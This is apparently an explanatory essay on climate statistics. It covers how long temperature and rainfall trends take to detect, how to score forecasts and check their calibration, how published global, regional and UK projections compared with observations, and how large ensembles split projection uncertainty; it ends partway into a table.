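*Change point detection in ERA5 ground temperature time series* (2025) finds that temperature trends over 5 and 10 years vary in size and even in sign, but become stable at 15 to 20 years. Relative to the trend, fluctuations are much larger at a single location than in the global average.

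### Correlated years and moved gauges

The waits so far assume that each year's noise is independent. In global temperature it isn't, because the oceans hold heat from one year to the next. A warm year tends to follow a warm year, and a run of them looks like a trend. If φ is the correlation between one year's noise and the next, the wait grows by a factor of about

((1 + φ) / (1 − φ))^(1/3)

*Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) gives φ as about 0.53 for global temperature, which makes the factor 1.48 and lengthens the 15 years to 22. Researchers also have to estimate φ from the same short record, and Weatherhead and colleagues point out that this takes considerably more data than estimating the size of the noise.

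Rainfall totals are less correlated from year to year. *Data-driven analysis of annual rain distributions* (2023) found no significant correlation between successive years at any of 16 stations in Israel, so the simple formula is probably about right there. But a record with almost no correlation between successive years can still contain swings that last for decades. *Detected changes in precipitation extremes at their native scales* (2019) looked for changes in extreme rainfall at American stations over 68 years. It does not attribute the changes to warming, because a slow oscillation of the North Atlantic moved in roughly one direction over the same period and could have caused them. The formula gives the time needed to detect a trend, whatever its cause, and showing that greenhouse gases caused the trend takes further evidence.

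Measurements can also shift when a weather service moves a station or fits a new gauge that catches slightly more rain than the old one. Weatherhead and colleagues show that a shift of unknown size halfway through a record multiplies the time needed to detect a trend by about 1.59, which would turn 143 years into 227. Ignoring the shift is worse, because it biases the trend itself. If a gauge installed halfway through a 50-year record catches 5% more rain, the fitted trend will be 0.15% a year too high, when the trend the researcher is looking for may be only 0.1% a year. Side-by-side measurements with the old and new gauges can remove most of this error, if they were made at the time.

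### Whether global warming has sped up

Global temperature has the best signal-to-noise ratio of any quantity here, yet researchers took years to reach even partial agreement on whether its rise has accelerated. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) fitted two connected lines to one temperature record. The warming rate was 0.019 °C a year from 1970 to 2012 and 0.029 °C a year from 2013 to 2023, an increase of 53%. They calculated that the recent rate would have to be at least 0.039 °C a year to be distinguishable from the earlier one. The increase is hard to detect because the standard error of such a short trend is about as large as the apparent speed-up. An eleven-year slope fitted on its own, with noise of 0.1 °C, has a standard error of 0.0095 °C a year even without autocorrelation.

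With more years of data, a much smaller speed-up in warming would be detectable. By one estimate, a speed-up that began in 2010 had to be at least 84% to be detectable in 2024, but 39% would be enough in 2040. Deliberately ignoring the autocorrelation made the same kind of analysis find several changes in the warming rate after 1970, all of them spurious.

The other way to shorten the wait is to reduce the noise. Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, estimated the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and the sun on five temperature records and subtracted them. The acceleration is not significant at the usual 95% level in the raw data, but it is significant at over 98% in all five adjusted records. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, finds their methods generally sound but objects that their tests leave out the uncertainty in the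 subtraction. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, allowed for El Niño and the sun and found that the acceleration first became detectable in mid-2023 in one record, late 2023 in another and mid-2024 in a third. In the other two it was not yet detectable at the end of 2025 once the test allowed for repeated looks at the data, although a single test on the whole period was significant in all five.

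The acceleration in warming is probably real, since climate models also simulate one. Lenssen found that the average trend in models with a plausible climate sensitivity rose from 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 °C per decade in 2013–2025. But the trends of individual runs overlap a good deal between the two periods, and the observed temperatures are equivalent to only one run.

Subtracting El Niño would help less with rainfall. If it explained a third of the yearly variance in a region's rain, which would be a lot in most places, removing it would lower s by 18% and shorten the wait from 143 years to 125.

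### Scoring a vague forecast against a precise one

Many forecasts of local rainfall give such wide ranges that almost any outcome fits them. Forecast A might put the change in a valley's rainfall between 1996–2015 and 2041–2060 at 0%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, while forecast B might put it at +8%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Both describe the forced response, which is the change caused by external factors such as greenhouse gases rather than by natural variability.

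The measured change also includes random variation from year to year. If that variation is 15%, a 20-year average has a standard error of 15/√20 = 3.4%, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 4.7%. Adding this to each forecast's own uncertainty gives a standard deviation for the change the gauges will measure of √(10² + 4.7²) = 11.1% under A and √(3² + 4.7²) = 5.6% under B.

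The log score, a standard measure of such forecasts, is the natural logarithm of the probability density that a forecast assigned to the value that occurred, so a higher score is better. A narrow forecast scores well if it contains the outcome and poorly if it misses. Raising e to the difference between two forecasts' scores gives the odds by which the outcome favours one forecast over the other.

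| Measured change | Log score, A | Log score, B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | −3.43 | −5.33 | 7 to 1 for A |
| 0% | −3.32 | −3.66 | 1.4 to 1 for A |
| +5% | −3.43 | −2.79 | 2 to 1 for B |
| +8% | −3.58 | −2.64 | 2.6 to 1 for B |
| +11% | −3.82 | −2.79 | 2.8 to 1 for B |

So if the valley's rain has increased by 5% by 2060, the evidence favors B by only about 2 to 1. If it has increased by exactly the 8% that B projected, the odds are still only 2.6 to 1. They never exceed 2.8 to 1, which they reach near +11%, because A also gave some probability to all of these outcomes. The evidence against B could be much stronger, about 7 to 1 if rain decreased by 5%.

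If B is correct, an average outcome multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.8. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take five or six independent valleys, each with its own pair of forecasts like these. If A's wide spread is correct, three valleys would give odds of 20 to 1 in A's favour slightly more often than not. The outcome in one valley can therefore sometimes discredit an overconfident forecast, but it adds little support for a precise forecast that is correct.

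### Checking whether 90% intervals deserve the name

A forecaster's intervals may also be too narrow, even if the central estimates are fine. The direct test is to count how many outcomes fall outside them. With 30 independent outcomes and accurate 90% intervals, about three should fall outside, and seven or more would do so only 2.6% of the time. If the intervals actually cover only 70% of outcomes, seven or more would fall outside 84% of the time. About 30 outcomes are therefore enough to detect overconfidence this large.

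Milder overconfidence is much harder to detect. It takes about 100 outcomes to show that 90% intervals cover only 80%. It takes around 30 to show that intervals are far too wide, because even a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals would contain all of 29 outcomes about 5% of the time.

One valley provides a new 20-year average only every 20 years, so collecting 30 outcomes there would take about 600 years. The only practical alternative is to use many valleys at once, but then the forecast errors in different valleys have to be independent. If a model's global warming is 20% too low, its temperature forecasts will be too low in every valley, so 30 misses may all reflect the same error. Rainfall forecasts share less of this error because most of their uncertainty is local, but a model that puts a storm track in the wrong place will be wrong along the whole track.

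### Rare storms and station-years

Floods come from events so rare that a single gauge may record only one or two in a century. The data are therefore best counted in station-years, where one station-year is one year of data from one station. Suppose a storm used to come once in 100 years, and a projection claims it now comes once in 50. A gauge with 100 years of data has a 37% chance of recording no such storm if nothing has changed, and a 13% chance if the projection is right. Even a record of two such storms favours the projection over no change by only about 1.5 to 1.

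With 1,250 independent station-years, the expected number of storms is 12.5 at the old rate and 25 at the new one. A researcher could accept the doubling if there are at least 19 storms. The count reaches 19 about 5% of the time at the old rate and about 91% of the time at the new one. With a smaller sample, the researcher would more often accept a doubling that hasn't happened, miss one that has, or both. In the engineer's problem from the end of the last section, the 96 mm day comes once in 49 years if heavy rain increases by 4% per degree and once in 30 years if it increases by 7%. Distinguishing the two possibilities takes about 1,300 station-years.

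All 1,300 station-years have to come from roughly the same climate. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) puts human-caused warming at 0.27 °C per decade, so even a 20-year window includes about half a degree of warming. Collecting 1,300 station-years within 20 years takes 65 independent gauges. Modellers have the same difficulty when they compare extremes in simulations of the present and the future, though they can run the model for longer. *Statistical limitations for diagnosing changes in extremes from climate model simulations* (Frei, 2003) calculates how the chance of detecting a change depends on the rarity of the event and the length of the run.

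Using the wettest day of every year is more efficient than counting only the storms above a threshold, which discards most of the data. In the engineer's town these yearly maxima average about 56 mm, with a standard deviation of 13 mm, or 23%. If they grow by 7% per degree and the world keeps warming at 0.27 °C per decade, the trend is 0.19% a year, and by the formula a test at one gauge would take about 125 years. But to infer the change in a 1-in-100-year storm from a change in the average maximum, we have to assume a shape for the curve that describes the distribution of the maxima. *Data-driven analysis of annual rain distributions* warns that the choice of curve is somewhat arbitrary for records shorter than a century, and that different curves can give different odds for the extreme years.

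### Pooling places, and what neighbours cost

Averaging k independent gauges with the same trend divides the noise by √k and the time needed to detect the trend by the cube root of k. Twenty gauges like the one in the town would cut that time from 125 years to 46. Ziegler and colleagues found the same effect with yearly rainfall. The projected trend would take 116 years to detect in the Mississippi basin as a whole, but 48 years in the average over North America.

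Nearby gauges are not independent, however, because the same storm soaks several of them. If every pair of N gauges has a correlation of r, the group is worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent gauges. Twenty-five gauges with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about three, and no number of extra gauges in the same area could raise the total above 1/r, or 3.3. At that rate, collecting 1,250 independent station-years would take about 410 years instead of 50. Correlations are weaker for the rarest local downpours, which may hit one town and miss the next. With r = 0.05, 100 gauges are worth about 17 and the same target takes 74 years. Gauges in different regions help more than a dense network in one, but the farther apart they are, the less reason there is to think that they all have the same trend.

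The correlation also complicates the common practice of testing each gauge separately and counting those with significant trends. *On the role of serial correlation and field significance* examines 100-year daily records of extreme rain from 1,087 gauges around the world. Even with no trends anywhere, a test at the 5% level would flag about 54 of them. If the gauges are correlated, the false alarms tend to cluster, and on a map the clusters look like a regional change. *Space-time Trends in U.S. Meteorological Droughts* (2015) found that rainfall series within a region generally rise and fall together, and it applied a correction that limits the share of false alarms among the trends it reported. Using simulated data, the study of 1,087 gauges found that such corrections reduce false alarms but also cause tests to miss more of the real trends.

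Pooling data from many stations can show that extreme rain is increasing by about 7% per degree of warming on average, and researchers have found broad agreement with that figure worldwide. But a local planner wants to know the rate in one valley, which could still be 2% or 12%. Pooled data are good evidence about the physics that the places share, mostly the extra moisture in warmer air, but much weaker evidence about the winds in any one place.

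### A correct forecast and a dry valley

Suppose a model gets the forced response in one valley exactly right, at +4% between the two 20-year periods. The measured change will have a standard error of 4.7%, so there is a 90% chance that the gauges show a change between −4% and +12%. There is also a 20% chance that the valley gets drier, in which case farmers there would reasonably say that the forecast had failed. Chance could also make a bad model look good. If the true forced response were −4%, the valley would still have a 20% chance of getting wetter, as the model forecast.

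More accurate models cannot remove this uncertainty. Hawkins and Sutton found that the signal-to-noise ratio for regional rainfall over the next few decades is often below 1 even if the models have no errors. Chance also matters more as the region gets smaller. *Precipitation extremes and depth-duration-frequency under internal climate variability* (2018) cites three studies which found that local and regional rainfall trends are likely to stay within the range of internal variability over most of the globe throughout this century.

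The forced response can still be tested, but only over many valleys. If thirty independent valleys all had a correct forecast of +4%, about six would still get drier. But their average change would fall within about 1.7 percentage points of 4% in 95 cases out of 100, which is precise enough to reject a forecast of no change or one of +8%.

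## Published projections compared with what happened

The most direct way to test a projection is to compare it with what happened in the decades after it was published. Researchers have done this repeatedly for global temperature, much less often for regional temperature, and rarely for regional rainfall.

### Seventeen projections of global temperature

Hausfather and colleagues searched the scientific literature for old projections of global temperature that also gave the carbon dioxide path behind them. They found 14 projections in 11 papers published from 1970 to 1993. The main projections from the IPCC's first three reports, of 1990, 1995 and 2001, brought the total to 17. For each projection, they used only the years from publication to 2017, or to the projection's last year if that came sooner.

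The study compared each projection with five temperature records and with 1,000 estimates of how forcing had actually changed. It counted a projection as consistent with the observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

By this standard, 10 of the 17 projections got the warming over time right, four warmed too fast and three too slowly. But only about nine used a realistic growth in forcing. Most overestimated future carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million. So Hausfather and colleagues also compared the warming per unit of forcing, the "implied TCR" calculation from the first section. On that measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

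The skill score against a forecast of no change averaged 0.69 on both measures, which means an error of about 31% of the observed warming. The table gives the scores for some of the projections.

| Projection | Years scored | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
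| Nordhaus, 1977 | 1977–2017 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1981, Scenario 1 | 1981–2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Manabe and Stouffer, 1993 | 1993–2017 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| IPCC, 2001 | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

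The test can detect a bad model. Rasool and Schneider's 1971 model, which had an unusually low climate sensitivity, did badly on both measures.

Comparing projected and observed warming over time can make a projection look better than it is. Mitchell's projection has one of the best scores on this measure, but it showed far too much warming for the forcing it assumed. Like several other models of the 1970s, Mitchell's assumed that the atmosphere adjusts at once to a change in forcing, which leaves out the heat that the deep ocean absorbs. It also left out every forcing except carbon dioxide, so its total forcing was too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, so they appear only in the score for warming per unit of forcing.

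Hausfather and colleagues found no sign that the projections as a group overestimated or underestimated warming. This is impressive for the projections made in the 1970s, when many scientists thought the world had been cooling for a few decades.

### Hansen's Scenario B

James Hansen's 1988 projections were part of testimony to the US Senate that year, and people have argued about them ever since. Scenario B, the middle of three, projected about 54% more warming than occurred between 1988 and 2017. Its skill score for warming over time is 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match.

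Much of the error came from the emissions assumptions. Forcing in Scenario B grew 27% faster than real forcing, mainly because Hansen's group expected more methane and more halocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 21% too much for the forcing it was given. This matches the skill of 0.79 in the last column of the table. Given the uncertainty in the observations, a 21% excess is still consistent with them.

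The emissions guess therefore explains a bit more than half of the overshoot. Most of the remainder probably comes from the model, which had an ECS of about 4.2 °C, above the range the IPCC now considers likely. Some of it arises because the models' figures are for air temperature everywhere, while the observed records use water temperature over the oceans. When modellers calculate both in the same way, the models' warming trends are about 7% lower. For Scenario B, this would cut the 21% to about 13%.

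Scenario C assumed drastic emissions cuts that did not happen, yet it scored higher than Scenario B on warming over time, 0.66 to 0.48. Ranking the three scenarios by temperature alone in 2017 would therefore have put Scenario C first.

That ranking has since changed. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, which climate scientists update every year, gives trends from 1984 to the latest data. The Earth has warmed by 0.23 °C per decade, compared with 0.35 in Scenario A, 0.29 in Scenario B and 0.15 in Scenario C. By the same formula as before, the skill scores are now 0.48 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.65 for C. Scenario B's warming is now 26% too fast, down from 54%, although the projection itself has not changed. Starting in 1984 rather than 1988 probably accounts for some of the difference, and the very hot years after 2017 for much of the rest. An error estimated from a single thirty-year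 trend can evidently halve within a decade.

### How much the good scores prove

"No change" was a fair baseline in 1970, when nobody could see a warming trend in the data. By 2001 it was easy to beat, because the world had been warming for three decades and anyone could have extended the line. A guess of 0.17 °C per decade made in 1984 would have missed the observed 0.23 by 0.06, the same error as Scenario B, so Scenario B's skill against that guess would be zero. There was little reason to pick 0.17 in 1984 without some physics, so the early projections deserve credit, but the later ones deserve less than their scores suggest.

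The 17 projections are also far from 17 independent tests. Hansen's 1988 paper supplied three of them and his 1981 paper two, and the IPCC's first three reports used simple models tuned to match more complex ones. Eleven of the scoring periods end in 2017 and share the years from 2001 on, and another five cover almost the same years, from the early 1970s to 2000. A slow swing in the oceans that added some warming during either shared stretch would have shifted the scores of every projection in that group.

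The record is also often short. The IPCC's 2007 projection, which Hausfather and colleagues left out of their main analysis, had a skill score of 0.56, with an uncertainty range of 0.35 to 0.92. Even the 2001 projection, which can be compared with 16 years of observations, has a range of 0.15 to 0.98.

There is fairly solid evidence that modellers who had seen little sign of warming predicted its global rate to within about a third. Errors in the forcing they assumed explain several of the worst misses. But the scores are too imprecise to distinguish a model with a transient climate response (TCR) of 1.6 °C from one with 2.0 °C, and they don't measure how well the models predict rainfall.

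### Newer models and the recent heat

The later projections come from successive rounds of CMIP. Each round uses recorded emissions up to a certain year and assumed emissions after that. Zeke Hausfather's December 2025 analysis on Skeptical Science, *Comparing climate models with observations*, compares three rounds with temperatures up to 2025.

| Round | Modellers ran it around | Assumed path starts after | Average warming since 1970 | Trends over roughly the last 20 years |
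|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | 2004 | 2000 | About right | Too slow; observations lie above almost all models |
| CMIP5 | 2011 | 2005 | About 10% too fast | Too slow; observations near or above the top of the range |
| CMIP6, all models | 2020 | 2014 | About 23% too fast | About right |
| CMIP6, without the hot models | 2020 | 2014 | About right | Observations inside the range |

The column for warming since 1970 is mostly a hindcast. CMIP3 modellers used recorded emissions for 31 of those 56 years and already knew the temperatures, and this is the period over which their models look best. Only the years after about 2004 test the models properly, and in those years the Earth warmed faster than nearly all of them projected.

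There are three possible explanations for the faster warming, and they have different consequences for the models.

Warming from 2011 to 2025 was about 0.4 °C per decade, and Hausfather thinks it quite likely that internal variability, the climate's own chance fluctuations, supplied part of it. The period began with a strong La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, and included the El Niño of 2024, a sequence that tilts the trend upwards.

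Between 1998 and 2012 the Earth warmed more slowly than models had projected, and scientists and journalists spent years discussing a "pause". Part of the gap came from a change in measurement, as buoys replaced ships as the source of ocean temperatures, and much of the rest came from internal variability that later reversed. Foster and Rahmstorf cite work that found the slowdown was never statistically significant. Observed temperatures now exceed the CMIP5 projections by more than they fell short of them in 2012.

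Forcing may also have grown faster than the scenarios assumed. Lenssen points out that real emissions have departed from the scenarios in ways that include cleaner air in China and new limits on sulphur in ship fuel, both of which reduce the aerosols that cool the planet. Foster and Rahmstorf cite an estimate that total human-caused forcing grew by 0.4 W/m² per decade in 2000–2009 and by 0.6 in 2010–2019. By the first section's approximation of about 1 °C per 2 W/m², warming would speed up from 0.2 to 0.3 °C per decade with no change in the climate's sensitivity. If so, the forcing assumed in CMIP3 and CMIP5 was too low, where Hansen's was too high, and the models' physics may be fine.

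The remaining possibility is that the climate is more sensitive than it is in those models. The surface record alone is not enough to determine this. CICERO's analysis found that the warming trend over the first two decades of the century only weakly constrains climate sensitivity.

Researchers also disagree about how fast the Earth is warming now. Foster and Rahmstorf fitted their adjusted temperature records in two ways. A smooth curve gave 0.25 to 0.29 °C per decade at the end of the record, and two straight lines with a bend around 2013 gave 0.34 to 0.42. These ranges do not overlap, and Foster and Rahmstorf think the bent line fits the last decade better. Forster estimates that human-caused warming is 0.27 °C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4. If the rate is 0.27, the CMIP6 models are about right once the hot models are excluded. If it is 0.4, those remaining models warm too slowly,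 and some of the hot models look better than they did in 2022. At the end of 2025, Hausfather thought it was too early to tell.

The question has not become easier in 2026, because a very strong El Niño has been adding heat. In early November Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, projected that the year would end about 1.52 °C above the pre-industrial level and that 2027 would reach about 1.7 °C. He gave 2026 a 67% chance of passing 2024 as the warmest year, averaged over six temperature records, but the chance ranged from 97% in one record to below 20% in another. His projection for 2026 implied an average of about 1.73 °C for October to December. October was 1.75 °C above the pre-industrial level in the record of Copernicus, the European Union's climate service, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026). November was the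 first month on record more than 2 °C above that level, according to The Korea Herald's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026). The year will probably finish somewhat warmer than he projected.

A month at 2 °C is very weak evidence for or against a projection of long-term warming, which concerns averages over about 20 years. If 2027 reaches 1.7 °C, it will be roughly 0.3 °C above the underlying trend. One such year at the end of a 15-year record raises the fitted trend by about 0.075 °C per decade, enough to make a good model appear to underestimate warming. The same year raises the trend since 1970 by only about 0.005 °C per decade.

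The underlying warming is closer to what the models projected. At 0.27 °C per decade, human-caused warming would reach 1.5 °C around 2030, as do the averages of the CMIP3, CMIP5 and filtered CMIP6 models. The average of all the CMIP6 models reached it around 2025. The projections of global temperature are therefore still reasonably accurate, though they have matched observations less closely over the past 15 years than over the previous 40.

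### Regional temperatures projected in the early 1990s

The broad pattern of warming is more detailed than the global average but less detailed than the climate of a single region. In 1989 Ronald Stouffer, Syukuro Manabe and Kirk Bryan published a model run that projected where warming would be largest. Stouffer and Manabe checked it in 2017 and found that its main features had appeared. Land had warmed more than ocean, the Arctic had warmed the most, and the ocean around Antarctica had warmed very little. These features are the easiest part of the pattern to get right because they follow from fairly simple physics and cover huge areas.

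Michael Grose, James Risbey and Penny Whetton compared two sets of regional temperature projections for 2030 with the first 25 years of observations, assuming that the projected warming would occur at a steady rate. One set came from the IPCC's 1990 report, and the other was published in 1992 by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. *How reliable are climate projections?* (Pearce, 2016), a summary for the research programme that supported the work, reports that warming fell within the projected ranges in southern Australia, the Sahel, southern Europe and southern Asia. In northern Australia and central North America, it was at or below the low end of the range.

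The result of an informal comparison in Climate Lab Book's *Regional temperature this century* depended on how the model results were scaled. Observations for Central North America and Australia fell below the IPCC's range, but inside it after removing a scaling that the IPCC had applied to the model results. Removing it may be a sensible correction, but the agreement is weaker evidence because that choice was made after seeing the observations. The post calls the comparison "not a formal evaluation".

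Grose and his colleagues attribute the two misses to internal variability. Both regions include areas that cooled for decades while the planet warmed, which climate scientists call warming holes. In newer models, such holes are to be expected over 25 years but are less likely over the full 40 years to 2030. The explanation is plausible. If a region's temperature varies by 0.7 °C from year to year, a reasonable figure for the middle of a continent, the warming measured over 25 years has a standard error of about 0.5 °C, which is as much as some regions were expected to warm in that time. By the formula from the previous section, a trend of 0.03 °C a year would take about 41 years to detect in such a region.

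The four passes are weaker evidence for the same reason. If chance can push a region's temperature half a degree below its forced response, it can also push it into the range of a poor projection. The projected ranges were also wide, which made them easier to meet. In 1990, the IPCC estimated that the Sahel would warm by 1 to 3 °C by 2030, so the warming could vary threefold and still match the projection.

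Beating a forecast of "no change" is again too easy a test, because nearly every land region had warmed by 2015. A forecast that every region would warm at the average rate for land would also have done well. A regional projection shows skill of its own only if it does better than that forecast, by correctly identifying which regions warm more than average and which warm less. The record covers only six regions, two of them with warming holes, which is too few to show such skill.

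The IPCC's 1990 report also projected changes in rainfall by 2030, including 5 to 15% more summer rain in southern Asia and 5 to 15% less in southern Europe, and it stated that confidence in the regional estimates was low. Grose and his colleagues checked only temperature. A check of the rainfall figures after 25 years would have been nearly useless. If summer rain in southern Asia varies by 10% from year to year and increases by 10% in total between 1990 and 2030, the trend is 0.25% a year. Detecting it would take about 59 years, so the projection could not be confirmed or ruled out by 2030.

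### Four generations of British scenarios

Many governments publish national climate scenarios, which are sets of projections for planners. The UK published its scenarios in 1991, 1996, 1998 and 2002, and they became the basis for many schemes to adapt to climate change, according to Tudor Rose. In *How do UK climate scenarios compare with recent observations?*, Dessai and Hulme (2008) compared all four sets with the observed climate. They remark that researchers have rarely done this, although planners increasingly rely on such scenarios.

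One comparison of climate scenarios with observations used the Central England temperature record, which goes back to the seventeenth century, and average rainfall over England and Wales. It measured the change from the 1961–1990 average to the 1978–2007 average. Central England warmed faster than most of the scenarios had projected, particularly in summer. For most of the period, the scenarios were right about whether rainfall would increase or decrease, but the results were most ambiguous for summer.

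Every scenario correctly projected warming, but most projected it too slowly, at a time when critics of climate models were complaining that projected warming was too fast. Some of the shortfall could be chance. The two 30-year periods share the 13 years from 1978 to 1990, so the change between them depends on 17 new years and 17 dropped ones. If yearly temperature varies by 0.6 °C, the standard error of the change is 0.6 × √34 / 30, or about 0.12 °C. Chance could easily explain a gap of 0.1 °C between a scenario and the record, but a gap of 0.3 °C would be hard to explain that way.

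These results include less true forecasting than they appear to. When the 1991 scenarios were published, 16 years of the later period were still to come, compared with only five for the 2002 scenarios. Most of the change that the 2002 scenarios got right had already happened. The four generations of projections also aren't four independent tests, because all of them are compared with the same 30 years of English weather.

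### Why the right sign is a weak pass

Correctly projecting the sign of a rainfall change is weak evidence of a model's skill when the change is only a few per cent, even though the sign is what models most often disagree about.

Suppose a season's rain varies by 25% from year to year, which is plausible for one season over England. With the same two overlapping periods, the standard error of the measured change is 25 × √34 / 30, or about 4.9%. If a scenario projects 3% more rain and is exactly right, the measured change will be positive 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there is no forced change. A correct sign therefore favours the scenario over "no change" by only about 1.5 to 1, and a wrong sign favours "no change" by less than 2 to 1.

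Checking more seasons strengthens the evidence slowly. If all four seasons had the right sign and were independent of one another, the odds favoring the scenario over a coin toss would reach about 4.5 to 1. Someone tossing a coin for each season would get all four right one time in 16. It takes about 37 independent cases to reliably distinguish a coin toss from a scenario that gets the sign right 73% of the time. Nine or ten regions with four seasons each could provide that many, if the regions were far enough apart not to share their weather.

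The sign of a change also doesn't show its size, which matters more to an engineer. Suppose the real forced change is 3%. A scenario that projects 3% and one that projects 30% will both pass the test 73% of the time. Building a reservoir for the 30% change would be a costly mistake that the test would not reveal.

Regional temperature projections are hard to check for a different reason. Almost every land region has warmed over the past 50 years, so almost any projection of warming has the right sign. A correct sign therefore shows only that a projection was better than a forecast of cooling.

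A better check of rainfall projections would score the size of the change against the scenario's whole range, for instance with the log score from the previous section, over many regions at once. It would also need the original projections in usable form. RealClimate includes a comparison on its page only if modellers have left a public archive of processed results and somebody keeps the matching observations up to date. According to the page, many such archives exist but are hard to find. The page covers surface temperature, ocean and upper-air temperatures, and Arctic sea ice, but not regional rainfall.

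Projections are also hard to check because governments replace their scenarios every five to ten years. Planners reasonably want the latest science, and few people have a reason to go back and compare old scenarios with what happened. The Netherlands published a set in 2006 and replaced it in 2014 and again in 2023. A 30-year check of the 2006 set, which Dutch engineers began to use that year, will not be possible until 2036.

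## What large ensembles show about the role of chance

It will take decades of observations to check most local projections. In the meantime, modellers can use large ensembles to work out how much chance could change the result. Every run uses the same model and the same forcing, so the spread between runs is due to chance alone. The weather in any two runs becomes unrelated within a few weeks, and after some years the slow swings in their oceans differ too.

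### Many runs of one model

Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, used seven large ensembles of 16 to 100 runs, each from a different model. Some modelling centres change only the starting state of the atmosphere, very slightly, between runs. Others start the runs from different years of a long simulation, so the oceans also begin in different states.

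In the valley where the forced response is 4% more rain, chance gives the measured change a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. If a model had exactly these properties, the valley would get drier in about ten of 50 runs. The average of the 50 would still be within about 0.7 points of the forced response, but gauges in the real valley record only one outcome.

Real ensembles behave the same way. *Generative AI-Downscaling of Large Ensembles Project Unprecedented Future Droughts* (2025) uses a neural network to turn coarse model output into detailed maps of New Zealand. Runs of the same model disagreed about whether some regions would have wetter or drier summers by 2070–2099. Earlier detailed projections for the country used too few runs to show this, so they may overstate how certain the direction of change is. Temperature is less noisy, but it also varies between runs. In an example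 from *Uncertainty*, a chapter of a guide from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, two runs of one model under one scenario differ by 1 °C in regional warming by 2081–2100.

### Splitting the uncertainty into three parts

Large ensembles take a lot of computing, so for years researchers had to estimate the role of chance from a single run of each model. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, devised the method that most later work follows. They divided the variance of the projections into three parts:

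T = M + I + S

where T is the total, M comes from differences between models, I from internal variability and S from the choice of emissions scenario. They had 15 models, each with one run under each of three scenarios.

They fitted a smooth curve to each run from 1950 to 2099, using a fourth-order polynomial, which can change direction up to three times. They treated the curve as the forced response and departures from it as internal variability. I is the variance of those departures, averaged over the models. M is the variance among the models' curves within each scenario, averaged over the scenarios. S is the variance among the scenarios' average curves.

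Suppose that for one region the standard deviation of projected temperature is 0.3 °C from internal variability, 0.5 °C from differences between models and 0.1 °C from differences between emissions scenarios. The variances are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.01, so internal variability accounts for 26% of the total, models for 71% and emissions for 3%. The range of projections scales with the standard deviation rather than the variance, so removing internal variability altogether would narrow the range by only 14%.

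Hawkins and Sutton applied the method to temperature in regions roughly 2,000 km across. Internal variability accounted for 40–60% of the uncertainty in most regions for the next decade. By the fourth decade, model differences were the largest source of uncertainty almost everywhere, and by the ninth, the choice of scenario was the largest over much of the globe, though not at high latitudes. The method adds the three sources as if they did not interact, which isn't strictly true, but Lehner and colleagues report that a version with interactions gives similar results.

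### Where the smooth curve goes wrong

A smooth curve fits a slow natural swing as readily as it fits a forced trend. If the North Atlantic happens to warm for thirty years in one model's run, the curve for the British Isles bends upwards and the method counts the swing as forced. If the swing comes at a different time in another model's run, the two curves differ and the models appear to disagree.

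Lehner and colleagues measured this error by treating each run of one large ensemble as if it came from a different model. All the runs share one forced response, so the true model uncertainty is zero, and any model uncertainty estimated with the polynomial method is an error. They repeated this with each of the seven ensembles.

For global temperature, the older method's error peaks around 2020 at about 10% of the total uncertainty and falls below 5% by 2040. For global rainfall, it reaches about 25% in the 2020s. For temperature over the British Isles, the peak ranges from 10% to 50%, depending on the model. For summer rainfall in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, the error is also large and lasts the whole century. Lehner and colleagues conclude that the older method works reasonably well for global averages, where the error is generally under 20%, but that the error can reach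 50% for a region.

The mistake matters because better models could in principle remove the differences between models, but nothing can remove the uncertainty due to chance several decades ahead. For rainfall in a typical grid cell in the 2040s and 2050s, differences between models account for 59% of the uncertainty by the older method but 34% by the large ensembles. A funding agency that relied on the older figure would expect too much from model development.

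Large ensembles avoid most of the error because averaging many runs estimates the forced response better than fitting a curve to one run. Some chance variation remains in the average. Maher, Power and Marotzke (2021), in *More accurate quantification of model-to-model agreement in externally forced climatic responses*, correct for it by subtracting the internal variance divided by the number of runs. With 20 runs, the correction is a twentieth of the internal variance, which is small compared with the variance between models unless the models nearly agree.

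### The three shares, decade by decade

For global temperature, internal variability matters mainly in the first decade or so. Hawkins and Sutton found that 40 years ahead it makes projected warming uncertain by only about 10% either way. Differences between models add 25–40%, depending on the date, so internal variability accounts for roughly a tenth of the variance from the two sources combined. In every set of models that Lehner and colleagues examined, model differences are then the largest source of uncertainty until about mid-century, when the choice of scenario overtakes them, though this happens later in CMIP6.

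The table gives their shares for single grid cells, averaged over the world. Each cell is about 280 km wide at the equator. All changes are relative to 1995–2014. The share for internal variability is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Quantity | Decade | Internal variability | Models | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
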